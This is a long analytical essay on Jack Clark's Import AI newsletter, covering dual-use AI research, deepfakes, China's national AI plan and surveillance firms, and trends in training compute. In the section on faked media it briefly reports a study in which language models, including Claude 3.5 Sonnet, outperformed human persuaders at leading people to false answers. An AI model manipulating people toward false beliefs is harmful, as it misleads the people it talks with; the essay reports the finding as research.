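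In Issue 99 (June 2018), Clark reported on DeepPhish, a program by researchers at the security company Cyxtera Technologies. Defenders often use machine learning to recognize phishing links, and the researchers wanted to know whether attackers could use it to get past those filters. They collected fraudulent web addresses that had worked before and trained a model to continue an address from a short opening, much as a language model continues a sentence. The share of fraudulent addresses that got past automated detection rose from 0.69% to 20.90%.

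That is a thirtyfold increase in success against a filter, but people would still have to click on the link and type in a password for the attack to work. Clark concluded that the research "highlights how AI is an inherent omni-use technology", because the same basic components can detect fraudulent addresses or produce them. He was right about the components, but calling the whole technology omni-use doesn't help researchers decide what to publish. The Cyxtera team could have described its result and withheld the trained model and the list of successful addresses, which would have warned defenders while giving attackers less to work with.

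The CityFlow traffic videos fit the idea better, although Clark did not use the word when he covered them in Issue 140. Some of the videos are for re-identification, which means recognizing a vehicle that another camera filmed earlier. A city could use this to keep traffic moving, and Clark accepted that it would make transport safer and more efficient, but police could also use it to follow a driver. The software does the same thing in both cases, so researchers couldn't remove the harmful part and release the rest.

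Clark's request for some discussion of surveillance was mild. He had made a similar request in November 2016, when some readers objected to his criticism of a study that tried to infer criminality from photographs of faces. He replied in Issue 18 that he would have wanted much more of the paper to address its ethical context. Such discussion might make researchers think harder about what they release, but it would not stop a police force from using CityFlow.

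The third item is a drone experiment by the universities of Maryland and Zurich, which Clark described in *Import AI 151* in June 2019. He called drones "an omni-use platform" in the subheading. The researchers fitted a small drone with event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen instead of capturing whole pictures. One neural network cleans up the signal, another estimates how far the background has shifted because of the drone's own movement, and a third picks out objects that are moving on their own so that the drone can dodge them.

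In 30 trials with each kind of object, the drone dodged thrown balls and model cars 86% of the time. The rate fell to 76% when the researchers threw two objects in quick succession, 73% with an oddly shaped model aeroplane and 70% in poor light. The drone could also chase another drone. Clark said the system was not accurate enough for real use, but he expected people to be able to build drones at home that could avoid obstacles and follow a particular person. He thought the consequences would show how difficult it is to control the use and spread of AI.

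In the two items where Clark used the word, he went on to observe that sorting or control is difficult, but the word doesn't help anyone decide what to restrict. OpenAI's summary is more useful on that question because it includes advice about assessing risks and sharing selectively, and it does this using only the term "dual-use".

Calling AI "omni-use" does imply a stronger claim about regulation, that a law cannot sensibly ban a technology with so many uses. That is a reasonable argument against a ban. But Clark compared AI to axes and electricity in Issue 83, and governments have long had laws against some of the things people do with those, such as assault, which is illegal whatever the weapon. If AI is omni-use, this naturally suggests that governments should regulate particular uses of it, and Clark came round to a similar view within a year.

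### Catching fakes and punishing forgers

In February 2019, in Issue 133, Clark wrote approvingly of a bill on deepfakes, videos in which a neural network has replaced or altered somebody's face. He liked that it punished abuse without restricting basic research. The bill did not require anybody to classify algorithms as safe or dangerous. His approval is hard to reconcile with his statement that regulation was mostly a non-starter, unless "mostly" left room for laws like this one. OpenAI's decision that month to restrict the release of GPT-2 was consistent with the bill, since a laboratory can hold back its own research without a law requiring it.

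A law against faked video only works if people can recognize the fakes. A week before, in Issue 132, Clark had covered evidence that they often can't. In a test using FaceForensics, a collection of real and manipulated videos of faces, 143 people tried to tell the two apart. They were right 71% of the time with high-quality video and 61% with low-quality video. Random guessing would be right half the time if real and fake videos were equally common. The lower figure is probably more relevant, because websites compress uploaded videos, and compression blurs the small errors around the mouth and the edge of the face that give a fake away. One of the methods used to make the fakes was Face2Face, the system that had made Clark think of memes in 2016.

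Software can look for traces that people miss, and researchers need a large set of labelled fakes to train it. In Issue 134, however, Clark doubted that the contest between forgers and detectors would ever settle. There is a good technical reason for that doubt, because one common way to train an image generator is to pair it with a second network trained to spot fakes, and adjust the generator until its images get past. A forger who obtains a new detector can use it in the same way. Defenders may still keep the advantage for a while, especially if they don't publish their best detectors, but that means keeping research secret.

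In June 2019 Clark testified for OpenAI at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes, and he wrote about it in the OpenAI section of Issue 151. He had asked for suggestions through a public form on Twitter and received about 25. He wrote that he aimed to explain the "immense utility" of AI while arguing for measures to make society more resilient to cheap fakes.

The same issue describes how cheaply fake political speeches could be produced. Researchers at Global Pulse, a United Nations data project, and the University of Durham took a language model trained on Wikipedia articles and trained it further on 7,507 speeches from the UN General Assembly. This took about 13 hours and cost as little as $7.80. Some of the resulting passages read like extracts from real speeches. In one example, the model followed a sentence about terrorist attacks in Mogadishu with the hope that the country's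 children would be "left alone in the process of rebuilding their societies", which sounds diplomatic but makes little sense. The researchers found it harder to produce inflammatory speeches, because the UN data contained few of them. Somebody who wanted to stir up hatred would need different training data, but could find it easily.

### The harm already under way

*How Do Deepfakes Do Harm?*, an essay from March 2019, argues that popular accounts of deepfakes focused on hypothetical political misinformation when the real and present harm was pornography made without the subject's consent. Journalists had quickly exposed most of the few political deepfakes. People who wanted to mislead voters also had easier methods, such as cutting a genuine video to remove its context.

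The evidence on pornography was already strong. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) had described in January how someone put a woman's face, without her knowledge, on the body of a pornographic actress. The targets included private individuals as well as celebrities. The actress Scarlett Johansson said that even she could not stop it.

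The criticism applies to much of what Clark wrote. When he described faked media in Issues 40 and 83, he was thinking of propaganda and the loss of trust in recordings. None of the imagined cases in OpenAI's summary of the 2018 report involves sexual images. Someone could attack a private woman with such images using technology available by early 2019, without the backing of a state or criminal organization, so a study of security threats could easily miss this kind of attack.

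Issue 151 contains some support for the view that old methods were good enough. Jigsaw, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, paid $250 for a Russian troll campaign against a website it had set up itself. The campaign produced 730 tweets from 25 accounts and about 100 posts on forums and blogs. Clark headed the item with a question about buying "AI-infused cyberattacks", but nothing in his description of the campaign involves AI.

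Still, Clark had mostly been making forecasts, and a shortage of political deepfakes in 2019 could not prove them wrong. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that faked audio had circulated that year of a Slovak politician apparently plotting to steal an election and of Britain's opposition leader apparently losing his temper. Clark had described a similar case in Issue 83, in which a synthetic voice said things its owner had never said. The clips' circulation doesn't establish that they changed anyone's vote.

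In 2025, Clark reported in *Import AI 414* on a persuasion study that used no forged recordings. A large international group of researchers compared how well language models and people could influence others' answers to questions. The models, in particular Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were better than the human persuaders at leading people to both correct and false answers. Clark put the result under the heading "Superpersuasion is here". He co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude.

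## China's national AI plan and Chinese surveillance research

Unlike his warnings about faked media, which had little to do with any one country, Clark's reports on China dealt with what a government might do once it had decided to lead the world in AI. China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that decision on 20 July 2017, and Clark led Issue 52 with the news four days later.

"AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment," Clark wrote. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 shocked the American government into spending far more on science, education and space. Clark thought DeepMind's victories at Go, a game of great cultural importance in China, had helped provoke the new strategy. Under it, national and local governments and private companies would invest much more, so that China could become a world leader in AI by 2030. The US, by contrast, "consistently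 cuts its own science funding" and started few large scientific projects, he wrote. He warned that it might lose its technical lead "in certain areas" to countries more willing to pay for research.

He gave no figures for the American cuts. He also said nothing about what the Chinese government wanted to use AI for.

### What the plan contains

Clark linked to articles in The New York Times and China Daily. A full English translation, DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), came out on 1 August, a week too late for him to use. It has targets for three dates, with the size of the industry in Chinese yuan (RMB):

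| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

The planners claimed that China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents, and first in speech and image recognition. But they acknowledged that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading researchers. To close these gaps, they proposed recruiting scientists from abroad, making AI a university subject in its own right, teaching programming in schools and giving small companies tax breaks.

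Much of the plan concerns social control. The planners expected AI to help the authorities notice changes in "group cognition" and psychology promptly, and they called its role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable". They wanted better video analysis, better biometric identification (recognizing people by their faces or other physical features) and new "police products". They also wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results, for uses including command and defence equipment.

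The same planners promised ethical codes, laws, safety assessments and tougher penalties for abusing personal data. They also offered to work with other countries on "robot alienation", which seems to mean machines ceasing to serve human purposes. This would probably have interested Clark's readers, since he often covered AI safety research. Issue 52 also reported a $2.4 million grant for AI safety research in Montreal.

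### The other Chinese news in Issue 52

In the same issue, Clark reported that Chinese teams had won two of the three main categories at the last ImageNet competition, an annual contest in recognizing what photographs show. The winning error rate for classification was 2.25%, down from about 15% in 2012. The winners used a component called a "squeeze and excitation" block, which gives more weight to the visual features that matter most in a particular picture. Clark saw the wins as a sign of China's many public and private investments in AI.

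But he cautioned that many organizations probably tested their programs on ImageNet in private and entered the contest only when they wanted attention, as he said the startup Clarifai had in 2013 and Microsoft in 2015. The results therefore ranked only the organizations that chose to compete. The winners trained their models on 64 graphics chips from Nvidia, an American company, which fits the planners' admission about high-end chips.

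Clark also reported that SenseTime, a face-recognition company from Hong Kong, had raised $410 million. In his headline he called this, in quotation marks, the largest AI funding round ever. He listed customers such as China Mobile and Huawei but did not mention the police. He recommended looking at a SenseTime product that can tell a live face from a printed photograph.

Another item covered a graduation speech that Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, gave in May. Lee predicted an "Age of Plenty", with great progress against poverty and hunger. He also predicted that AI would replace half of human jobs within ten years and bring an "Age of Confusion", in which many people would become depressed. Clark wrote that this matched the mood he picked up from Chinese researchers and executives, who were full of optimism but had "a certain hardness" underneath, an awareness that AI would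 drastically alter the economy. One speech and some conversations are limited evidence about a country's AI industry, and Lee's remark about depression sounds more worried than hard.

### How well the Sputnik comparison holds up

Jeffrey Ding (2018), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traced the phrase in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* to two professors who had advised on the State Council's plan. He agreed that AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016 was a turning point in how China saw AI. Clark probably found the phrase in the New York Times article he linked to, and he repeated it as fact.

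Ding concluded that the plan mostly formalized work already in progress. By his account, the government started its "Internet Plus" programme, which is closely tied to AI, in 2015, before the Lee Sedol match. In 2016 it listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks for new industries. In February 2017 it made AI one of its scientific "megaprojects", and in June the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund. Some of these later steps may have been a reaction to the match. Ding also rejected the idea of a single campaign run from the top, because ministries, cities, companies and laboratories were all pursuing their own interests.

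The comparison also puts China in the position of the US in 1957, when the US had just discovered it was behind. AlphaGo came from a Google-owned laboratory. Yet Clark used the comparison to introduce a warning about American decline.

Ding compared AI capability in China and the US using four drivers of progress: chips, data, research, and the commercial industry. For each, he used the reliable figures available for both countries to estimate their shares of the world total, then combined the shares into a score out of 100. China scored 17 and the US 33. China led only in data, which would need more than four times the weight of each other driver to bring the two countries level. Ding called the index a first estimate and advised readers to look at the relative sizes rather than the exact numbers. He told a reporter that some of the rhetoric about China's advances had been "overblown", according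 to Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018).

All of this is consistent with Clark's claim, since he had written about a risk of losing the lead in certain areas, and a country can be far ahead while losing ground. Computer vision turned out to be such an area. In May 2020, Clark reported in *Import AI 196* that Baidu had won three of the four tracks of the AI City Challenge, a contest in analysing city video that more than 300 teams had entered (Clark, 2020). The following year, Chinese companies and universities took the first two places in all five categories, according to an article on the website of NIST, the American standards agency. Clark's caution about ImageNet applies here too. Cuts to American science funding probably had little to do with these results, since many of the winners were large companies and Chinese cities were buying this kind of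 software.

### Talk of a race

Some critics thought that comparisons like Clark's could do harm even when they were partly true. If officials in two countries each believe the other is racing, both have reason to spend more, share less and rush their testing, and each then takes the other's haste as proof that they were right. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than an arms race.

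*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter in a January 2019 report on American public opinion, warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions between the two countries. Matthew van der Merwe's guest column in Clark's *Import AI 129* covered the survey's findings on the public's forecasts, fears and lack of trust in AI developers, but not the chapter on China.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies also began to cite the race as an argument against regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would leave the US behind its Chinese competitors. Clark made a milder argument in Issue 52, using the rivalry to support public spending on science. Still, OpenAI stood to gain if people believed that national power depended on AI.

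In DigiChina's translation, China's planners call AI "a new focus of international competition" and cite other developed countries' strategies as a reason to have one, so they did not need American commentators to tell them about a race. Ding found that Chinese policymakers paid particular attention to American strategy, and thought it possible that the US could influence China's approach. This supports the critics where governments are concerned, but a newsletter with about ten thousand specialist readers can't have had much effect.

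In a January 2020 essay in *Import AI 181*, Clark (2020) touched on the same problem while discussing "chiplomacy", his word for countries using diplomacy to compete over computing resources. The US was pressing the Dutch government to stop the company ASML from selling China the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The foundation behind RISC-V, a free standard for designing processors, was moving from Delaware to Switzerland to make it easier to work with people in many countries. Clark observed that American trade policy had encouraged China to invest in its own chip designs. If China also began inventing its own manufacturing equipment, he expected the two sides' methods for making advanced chips to diverge in about twenty years.

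So Clark saw that pressure from one country could make the other a more independent rival. But he was writing about trade measures and did not ask whether commentary could have a similar effect. He ended by telling readers who thought the twentieth century's resource wars were bad to "just wait" for the technological ones, the kind of talk the critics objected to.

### Cameras, faces and stick figures

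Clark's newsletter first treated Chinese surveillance as a curiosity. *Import AI Newsletter 39*, from April 2017, opened with an "automated jaywalking cop" in Shenzhen. Cameras at a crossing picked out people who walked against the light, used face recognition on them and displayed their pictures in public. Clark cited People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and added no comment. He did raise ethical questions elsewhere in the issue. A few items later, he wrote "It's 2017, people" in mocking FaceApp, a photo app whose "hot" filter lightened people's skin.

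In the previous issue, Clark had admired Hikvision warehouse robots that sorted 200,000 packages a day for a Chinese delivery company. He joked that he would be happy with one of the robots, an arm and a large computer chip. He did not mention that Hikvision's main business is surveillance cameras.

SenseTime raised another $600 million in April 2018, and Clark put the news in the headline of Issue 89. Axios (2018) reported that the deal valued SenseTime at more than $4.5 billion, a record for a privately held AI company. SenseTime said that, as far as it knew, the Chinese police had used its technology only to catch criminals, but critics said that the authorities were using AI to target dissidents. The investors included the American chip company Qualcomm.

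By January 2019 Clark had become much more direct about surveillance. Issue 128 covered a pose estimation system from the face-recognition company Megvii and three Chinese universities. Pose estimation finds a person's joints in a picture, such as the shoulders, elbows and knees, and connects them into a stick figure. A games console can use the figure to follow a player's exercises.

The researchers modified the usual kind of network to keep detail that such networks tend to lose when they shrink an image. They also trained the system to place each joint roughly and then more precisely, and let different parts of the network share more of what they had detected. The system beat all earlier ones by a large margin on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

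Clark imagined the police using this to notice when a crowd of protesters was becoming more violent, or to find the one person in a busy station who was behaving oddly. He called the software "omni-use" because it would do the same work there as in the exercise game, and because progress in one branch of AI often helps another. His example was the residual network, the design with which Microsoft had won ImageNet in 2015. Better methods for sorting holiday photographs can also improve surveillance cameras, and preventing this at the research stage would require restricting much of computer vision.

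Clark's argument about the technology is good, but his imagined protest made the danger seem more hypothetical than it was. He left out what Megvii was already doing with the technology. Ding had translated material about Megvii's security work in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, in *ChinAI Newsletter #11*.

In April 2019 The New York Times reported that face-recognition systems across China were singling out Uyghurs, as summarized in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019). The newspaper had interviewed five people with direct knowledge of the systems and examined police databases. It called this the first known case of a government deliberately using AI for racial profiling.

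In October the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to 28 Chinese organizations that it linked to human rights violations in Xinjiang. *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK among the 28. Import AI had already covered Hikvision's robots, SenseTime's finances and Megvii's research, and had mentioned iFLYTEK as a SenseTime customer. The Chinese government accused the US of interfering in its internal affairs.

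Clark might seem stricter with Chinese researchers than with American ones. The first item in Issue 128 was about a group from American universities, Intel and Facebook that had collected five million images from 140 public cameras to test an object-detection program. Clark discussed how the program missed cars at night and did not mention surveillance, but his opening sentence on Megvii's work described it as surveillance technology.

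Other issues of the newsletter count against this suspicion. Clark complained about surveillance when he covered Nvidia's CityFlow videos. In *Import AI 150*, in June 2019, he concluded from a Saudi survey of vehicle-tracking research that deep learning was "irrevocably changing surveillance". In the same issue, Van der Merwe reported that the FBI had access to 641 million photographs of faces but had no solid estimate of how often its software produced false matches.

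### How the mix changed

Clark's writing on China expresses admiration for its research and worry about American decline and repression in China. In 2017 he wrote mostly about the first two, and treated the Shenzhen cameras as little more than an odd news item. His SenseTime headline in 2018 was about money. Repression became prominent in 2019, although the admiration continued. A week after the Megvii item, Clark welcomed a collection of 18 million labelled images from the Chinese company Tencent, and wondered how a system trained on it had apparently beaten one Google had trained on almost twenty times as much data.

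By 2020, in the essay on chiplomacy, Clark was describing the US as a country using its power to hold China back, rather than one neglecting its science. He covered the AI City Challenge that May with both admiration and unease, writing that city surveillance was "getting really good" and that the contest showed what "21st century Information Empires" look like.

The trend is rough because it rests on a handful of issues out of about 160. The news from Xinjiang probably explains part of it. The newsletter's format may explain another part, since the regular comments in 2019 gave Clark an obvious place to express worries.

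In mid-2025, Clark gave the headline "Turnkey authoritarianism via AI" to an item in *Import AI 419* on a Fudan University dataset for tracking pedestrians through crowds. He argued that police states used to be expensive to run and that AI makes them much cheaper. A week earlier, he had covered Chinese researchers who partly trained a model of more than 100 billion parameters over slow network connections. He thought that if such methods kept improving, many more groups could build large models without giant data centres. In a July headline in *Import AI 421*, he called Kimi 2 "a great Chinese open weight model", meaning one that anybody can download and run. Its makers compete with Clark's company, Anthropic.

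## Measuring progress by computing power and training time

In February 2019, Clark reported in Issue 135 of *Import AI* that researchers at the company SenseTime and Nanyang Technological University had trained AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs in 1.5 minutes, using 512 graphics chips, or GPUs. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. ResNet-50, a deeper and more accurate network, took them 7.3 minutes. Both networks were years old, and the researchers were trying only to train them faster.

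Clark wrote that people can track AI progress by recording how systems score on tests, much as an engineer measures the performance of a new engine. They can also measure the infrastructure that produces the systems, which is more like timing how long a factory takes to fit the engine into a car.

Training time matters because researchers find good designs largely by trial and error. A team that waits a week or two for each result can run a few dozen experiments a year, one after another, while a team that waits seven minutes can run more than that in a working day. A fall in training time may therefore give earlier warning of further progress than test scores, which measure what researchers have already achieved.

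In Issue 135, Clark concluded from this that organizations that invested in infrastructure would run more experiments, which would affect "the competitive structure of markets". His employer, OpenAI, had already argued nine months earlier that government officials act slowly and can't respond to a change they haven't noticed. It made this argument in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of an analysis published as *AI and compute* (2018). "Foresight is essential to responsible policymaking," the company wrote, and it wanted work on safety and malicious use to start at once. Clark's stated aim for the newsletter today, to solve "information asymmetries", rests on similar reasoning.

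### Faster training, mostly from more chips

Clark had been reporting training times since at least June 2017. In Issue 46, under the heading "Compute as AI's strategic fulcrum", he wrote that training on ImageNet had taken a week or two on a single GPU in 2012, and that Facebook had now done it in an hour with 256 GPUs. He passed on a remark from Twitter that most people don't have easy access to that many.

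The next big improvement he reported came from the Chinese company Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University, which trained ResNet-50 in 6.6 minutes (Clark, 2018, *Import AI 106*). The table compares these results, dated by the issues that reported them, with AlexNet's original training run in 2012. The last column multiplies the training time by the number of chips.

| Date | Network | Trained by | Time | GPUs | GPU-hours |
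|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | its inventors | 5–6 days | 2 | about 260 |
| June 2017 | ResNet-50 | Facebook | 1 hour | 256 | 256 |
| August 2018 | ResNet-50 | Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist | 6.6 minutes | 2,048 | 225 |
| August 2018 | AlexNet | Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist | 4 minutes | 2,048 | 137 |
| February 2019 | ResNet-50 | SenseTime and Nanyang | 7.3 minutes | 512 | 62 |
| February 2019 | AlexNet | SenseTime and Nanyang | 1.5 minutes | 512 | 13 |

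The time needed to train ResNet-50 fell about ninefold between June 2017 and August 2018, but the GPU-hours hardly changed. Tencent was faster mainly because it used eight times as many chips. SenseTime's result six months later was slightly slower but needed only about a quarter of the GPU-hours. Newer chips probably explain part of that reduction, so the comparison is rough. Clark's measure, training time in minutes, hid this difference because it doesn't show whether a speedup came from greater efficiency or more chips.

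When a network is trained on many chips, each chip works on its own share of the photographs and calculates how the network's stored numbers should change. All the chips then have to combine their results before any can continue. With hundreds of chips, this exchange can take longer than the calculation, so adding more may not speed up training much. According to Synced (2019), the SenseTime researchers found that popular free software ran only 2.5 times faster on 64 GPUs than on one. Their own system, which bundled many small messages into fewer large ones, ran about 410 times faster on 512 GPUs than on one.

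Accuracy can also suffer when a network learns from too many photographs at once. Tencent's system processed about 64,000 photographs between adjustments to the network. The company's researchers used a method called LARS, which sets the size of the adjustments separately for each layer. Without LARS, accuracy in one test fell from 76.2% to 73.2%.

Clark got the result slightly wrong in his headline. He described a model that took four minutes to train and had 75% accuracy, but the four-minute model was AlexNet, which reached 58.7%, and the 75% figure was for ResNet-50.

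### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

On 16 May 2018, OpenAI published estimates of how much computation went into training a selection of well-known AI systems. It found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold.

A 300,000-fold increase takes about 18.2 doublings. At 3.4 months each, that comes to 62 months, a little over five years, which is roughly the time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. If computation had doubled every two years, as in Moore's Law, it would have grown about sixfold over the same period (OpenAI gives sevenfold).

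OpenAI first published slightly different numbers. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's Law, and said the latter would have brought a 12-fold increase. The corrected version makes AI look even more unusual compared with ordinary computing, mostly because OpenAI changed its figure for the latter.

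The unit in the analysis is the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. OpenAI estimated the computing used in training in two ways. Where a paper gave enough detail, the analysts counted the operations needed to process one photograph or sentence and multiplied by the number of times the network processed one in training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and by the training time, usually assuming that the chips worked at a third of their capacity. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure 300,000-fold growth.

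Better chips explained some of the growth, but OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the results came from one to eight GPUs. By 2016 and 2017, new methods, including the huge batches of examples that Tencent would later use, had removed much of the earlier limit on using chips in parallel. The training records and the compute trend therefore both partly measured the ability to make thousands of chips work together.

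Issue 95 came out five days after the analysis, but neither that issue nor the next four had an item about it. This is surprising, because Clark had called compute a "strategic fulcrum" a year earlier, and two of those issues had a section of OpenAI news. He may have been avoiding promotion of his employer, as he seems to have done with Dota. If so, he left out figures directly relevant to a subject he had taught his readers to follow.

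### What the analysis left out

OpenAI had chosen famous systems that used a lot of computation for their time, so the trend describes the most compute-intensive work in the field, not typical research. The analysis covered only training, although OpenAI noted that most neural network computation went into running finished systems. It also didn't measure what the systems could do. OpenAI thought more compute led fairly predictably to better performance in many areas, but conceded that a massive training run sometimes "just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms".

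An appendix to the analysis lists important work that needed very little computing power, including two inventions that anyone watching only the largest training runs would have missed. The Transformer, the network design behind most later language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train in 2017. AlphaGo Zero used nearly 20,000 times as much, by OpenAI's growth figure. Generative adversarial networks, the paired networks behind many faked images, took less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

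Each operation also achieved more over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), who worked at OpenAI, calculated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Their result fills a gap in OpenAI's earlier analysis by showing that a count of operations understates progress, at least in image recognition.

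Clark recognized some of these limits. In Issue 140, he described TossingBot, a Google robot that picked up objects and threw them into boxes. It combined a handwritten program for the physics of throwing with a network that learned to correct the program's mistakes. The robot succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with 80.1% for people. Clark associated the computer scientist Rich Sutton with the view that compute is the main factor in AI research, and he called TossingBot a counterexample. But he added that the robot had practised extensively in simulation, which takes a lot of cheap computation.

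Clark had also warned about misusing measurements in general. In Issue 99, he covered a review of BLEU, a score that compares a computer's translation with human ones. The reviewer, a researcher at the University of Aberdeen, had gathered 284 comparisons between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. BLEU was useful for evaluating translation systems but not for judging individual texts or other kinds of generated writing. Clark advised using such a score only for its proper purpose. Applied to compute, this advice means treating the amount of computation as a measure of an organization's effort, and as only indirect evidence of how capable its systems are.

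### How long the trend could last

The most obvious objection was about money. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a July guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked what would happen if it continued.

OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, and concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". But it also estimated that the computing power used in the largest runs was growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a bill of a few million dollars would reach a trillion in five or six years unless chips became much cheaper. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years" if companies had enough economic incentive. It acknowledged that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last, and claimed only that it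 would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added later systems to OpenAI's chart and argued that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI announced it. By 2021, OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Later estimates covering systems up to mid-2021 put the doubling time since 2012 at about six months. At that rate, computation would grow about a thousandfold in five years, not 300,000-fold. Slower growth after 2018 may explain part of the difference, and OpenAI's choice of examples may explain the rest.

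The original rate of growth could not have continued to the present. From AlphaGo Zero to the end of 2025, it would have multiplied the size of the largest training run by hundreds of millions. In 2024, Clark estimated in *Import AI 367* that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that price, a run on the 2018 trend would have cost tens of trillions of dollars in 2025. The largest training runs have kept growing into 2026, but by much less than tenfold a year.

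Governments nevertheless began to track compute. Clark made his estimate to explain the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to report details of general-purpose systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, around 70 times what AlphaGo Zero used by OpenAI's figures. The American threshold at the time was 10^26, and Clark estimated that training a system at that level would cost $70 million. Lawmakers evidently found compute convenient for the reason OpenAI had given in 2018, that it is "unusually quantifiable". But algorithms improve, as Hernandez and Brown had measured, so a system below a fixed threshold can come to do what once required a system above it.

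### Small compute and big compute

If progress depends on buying more chips, people who can't buy them fall behind. Clark had worried about this since 2016, when he quoted Nando de Freitas on how few machines a university could afford, and he made it a regular theme between May 2018 and February 2019.

In Issue 96, Clark described a Google experiment that tested 13 image-recognition networks on 12 different tasks to see whether networks that did well on ImageNet also did well elsewhere. They did, but the link was weak unless the researchers trained the networks further on the new task. He called such work "Big Empiricism" and thought AI science was splitting into two tracks, one of them open only to a few wealthy organizations. In Issue 106, he compared computers to telescopes, because a bigger one lets a researcher see farther. He expected the race for faster training to produce interesting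 research, but also to divide the field into "low compute" and "high compute" work and widen the gulf between universities and companies.

By Issue 132, in February 2019, Clark was using the terms "small compute" and "big compute". One of his examples was BioBERT, a version of Google's language model BERT that other researchers had adapted to biomedical text. Google had trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books, and the researchers added 18 billion words from medical papers. BioBERT set records in identifying the names of diseases, chemicals, genes and proteins, and on three sets of medical questions, but it did badly on some other tasks.

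The extra training took more than 20 days on eight GPUs, and the researchers lacked the resources to use the largest version of BERT. Adapting the finished model to a particular task could take as little as an hour on one GPU, but only after somebody had done the longer training. Clark found the power structure behind this "a bit disturbing", because more and more research would depend on "the computational dividends of private AI developers".

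His other example was the Evolved Transformer. Google's researchers had a program generate many variations on the Transformer, train them, and keep and modify the most successful. The resulting design did better than the original on four language tests. But a search of this kind requires many training runs, and a full run for a single candidate took ten hours on one of Google's chips. The researchers had found no smaller test that predicted the result well. Clark thought universities would struggle to pay for this, and that companies with a lot of computing power could end up "racing ahead".

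The BioBERT case is the more worrying of the two. A university that can't run Google's search can still use the resulting network if Google publishes it. The BioBERT researchers depended on Google releasing BERT itself, and a company can decide to stop releasing its models. Later the same month, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2.

There was also evidence that small groups could compete. In April 2018, fast.ai, a small organization known for its free online courses, entered DAWNBench, a contest in training networks quickly. Clark's headline for Issue 92 mentioned its success alongside Google's. According to fast.ai's account, *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018), its entry took about three hours on a single rented machine, while Google's took about half an hour on a cluster that the public couldn't use. Four months later, fast.ai cut its time to 18 minutes using computers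 that anyone could rent. This was still nearly three times as long as Tencent's time of 6.6 minutes, which Clark had already reported.

ImageNet is a fixed and fairly small problem, so being a little behind on it is a minor handicap. Language models, however, were growing, and someone who could train a 2015 network cheaply couldn't necessarily afford to train the newest model. In a later addendum to its analysis, OpenAI advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, because some kinds were becoming more expensive. The money would help universities buy computing time, but they would still depend on companies whose budgets were growing faster than any research grant.

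### The AI Index

Clark also helped to collect measurements. In August 2018 he was on the steering committee of the AI Index, the Stanford project that tracks progress in AI, with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham and others, and spent a few hours a week on it. That month, in Issue 109, he advertised for someone to manage the project who enjoyed "disentangling hype from empirically verifiable reality".

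In issue 99, Clark listed some of the Index's figures as signs that AI was already having an economic effect. The economists Jason Furman and Robert Seamans had used them in a report on AI and the economy. One was a ninefold increase in AI papers since 1996, compared with a sixfold increase for computer science as a whole. The other was a fall of "26%" in the error rate on ImageNet between 2010 and 2017. This must mean 26 percentage points, because the winning error rate had fallen by about 85% since 2012 alone. The figures show that researchers were publishing more and that their systems had improved at one task, but neither measures an effect on wages or output.

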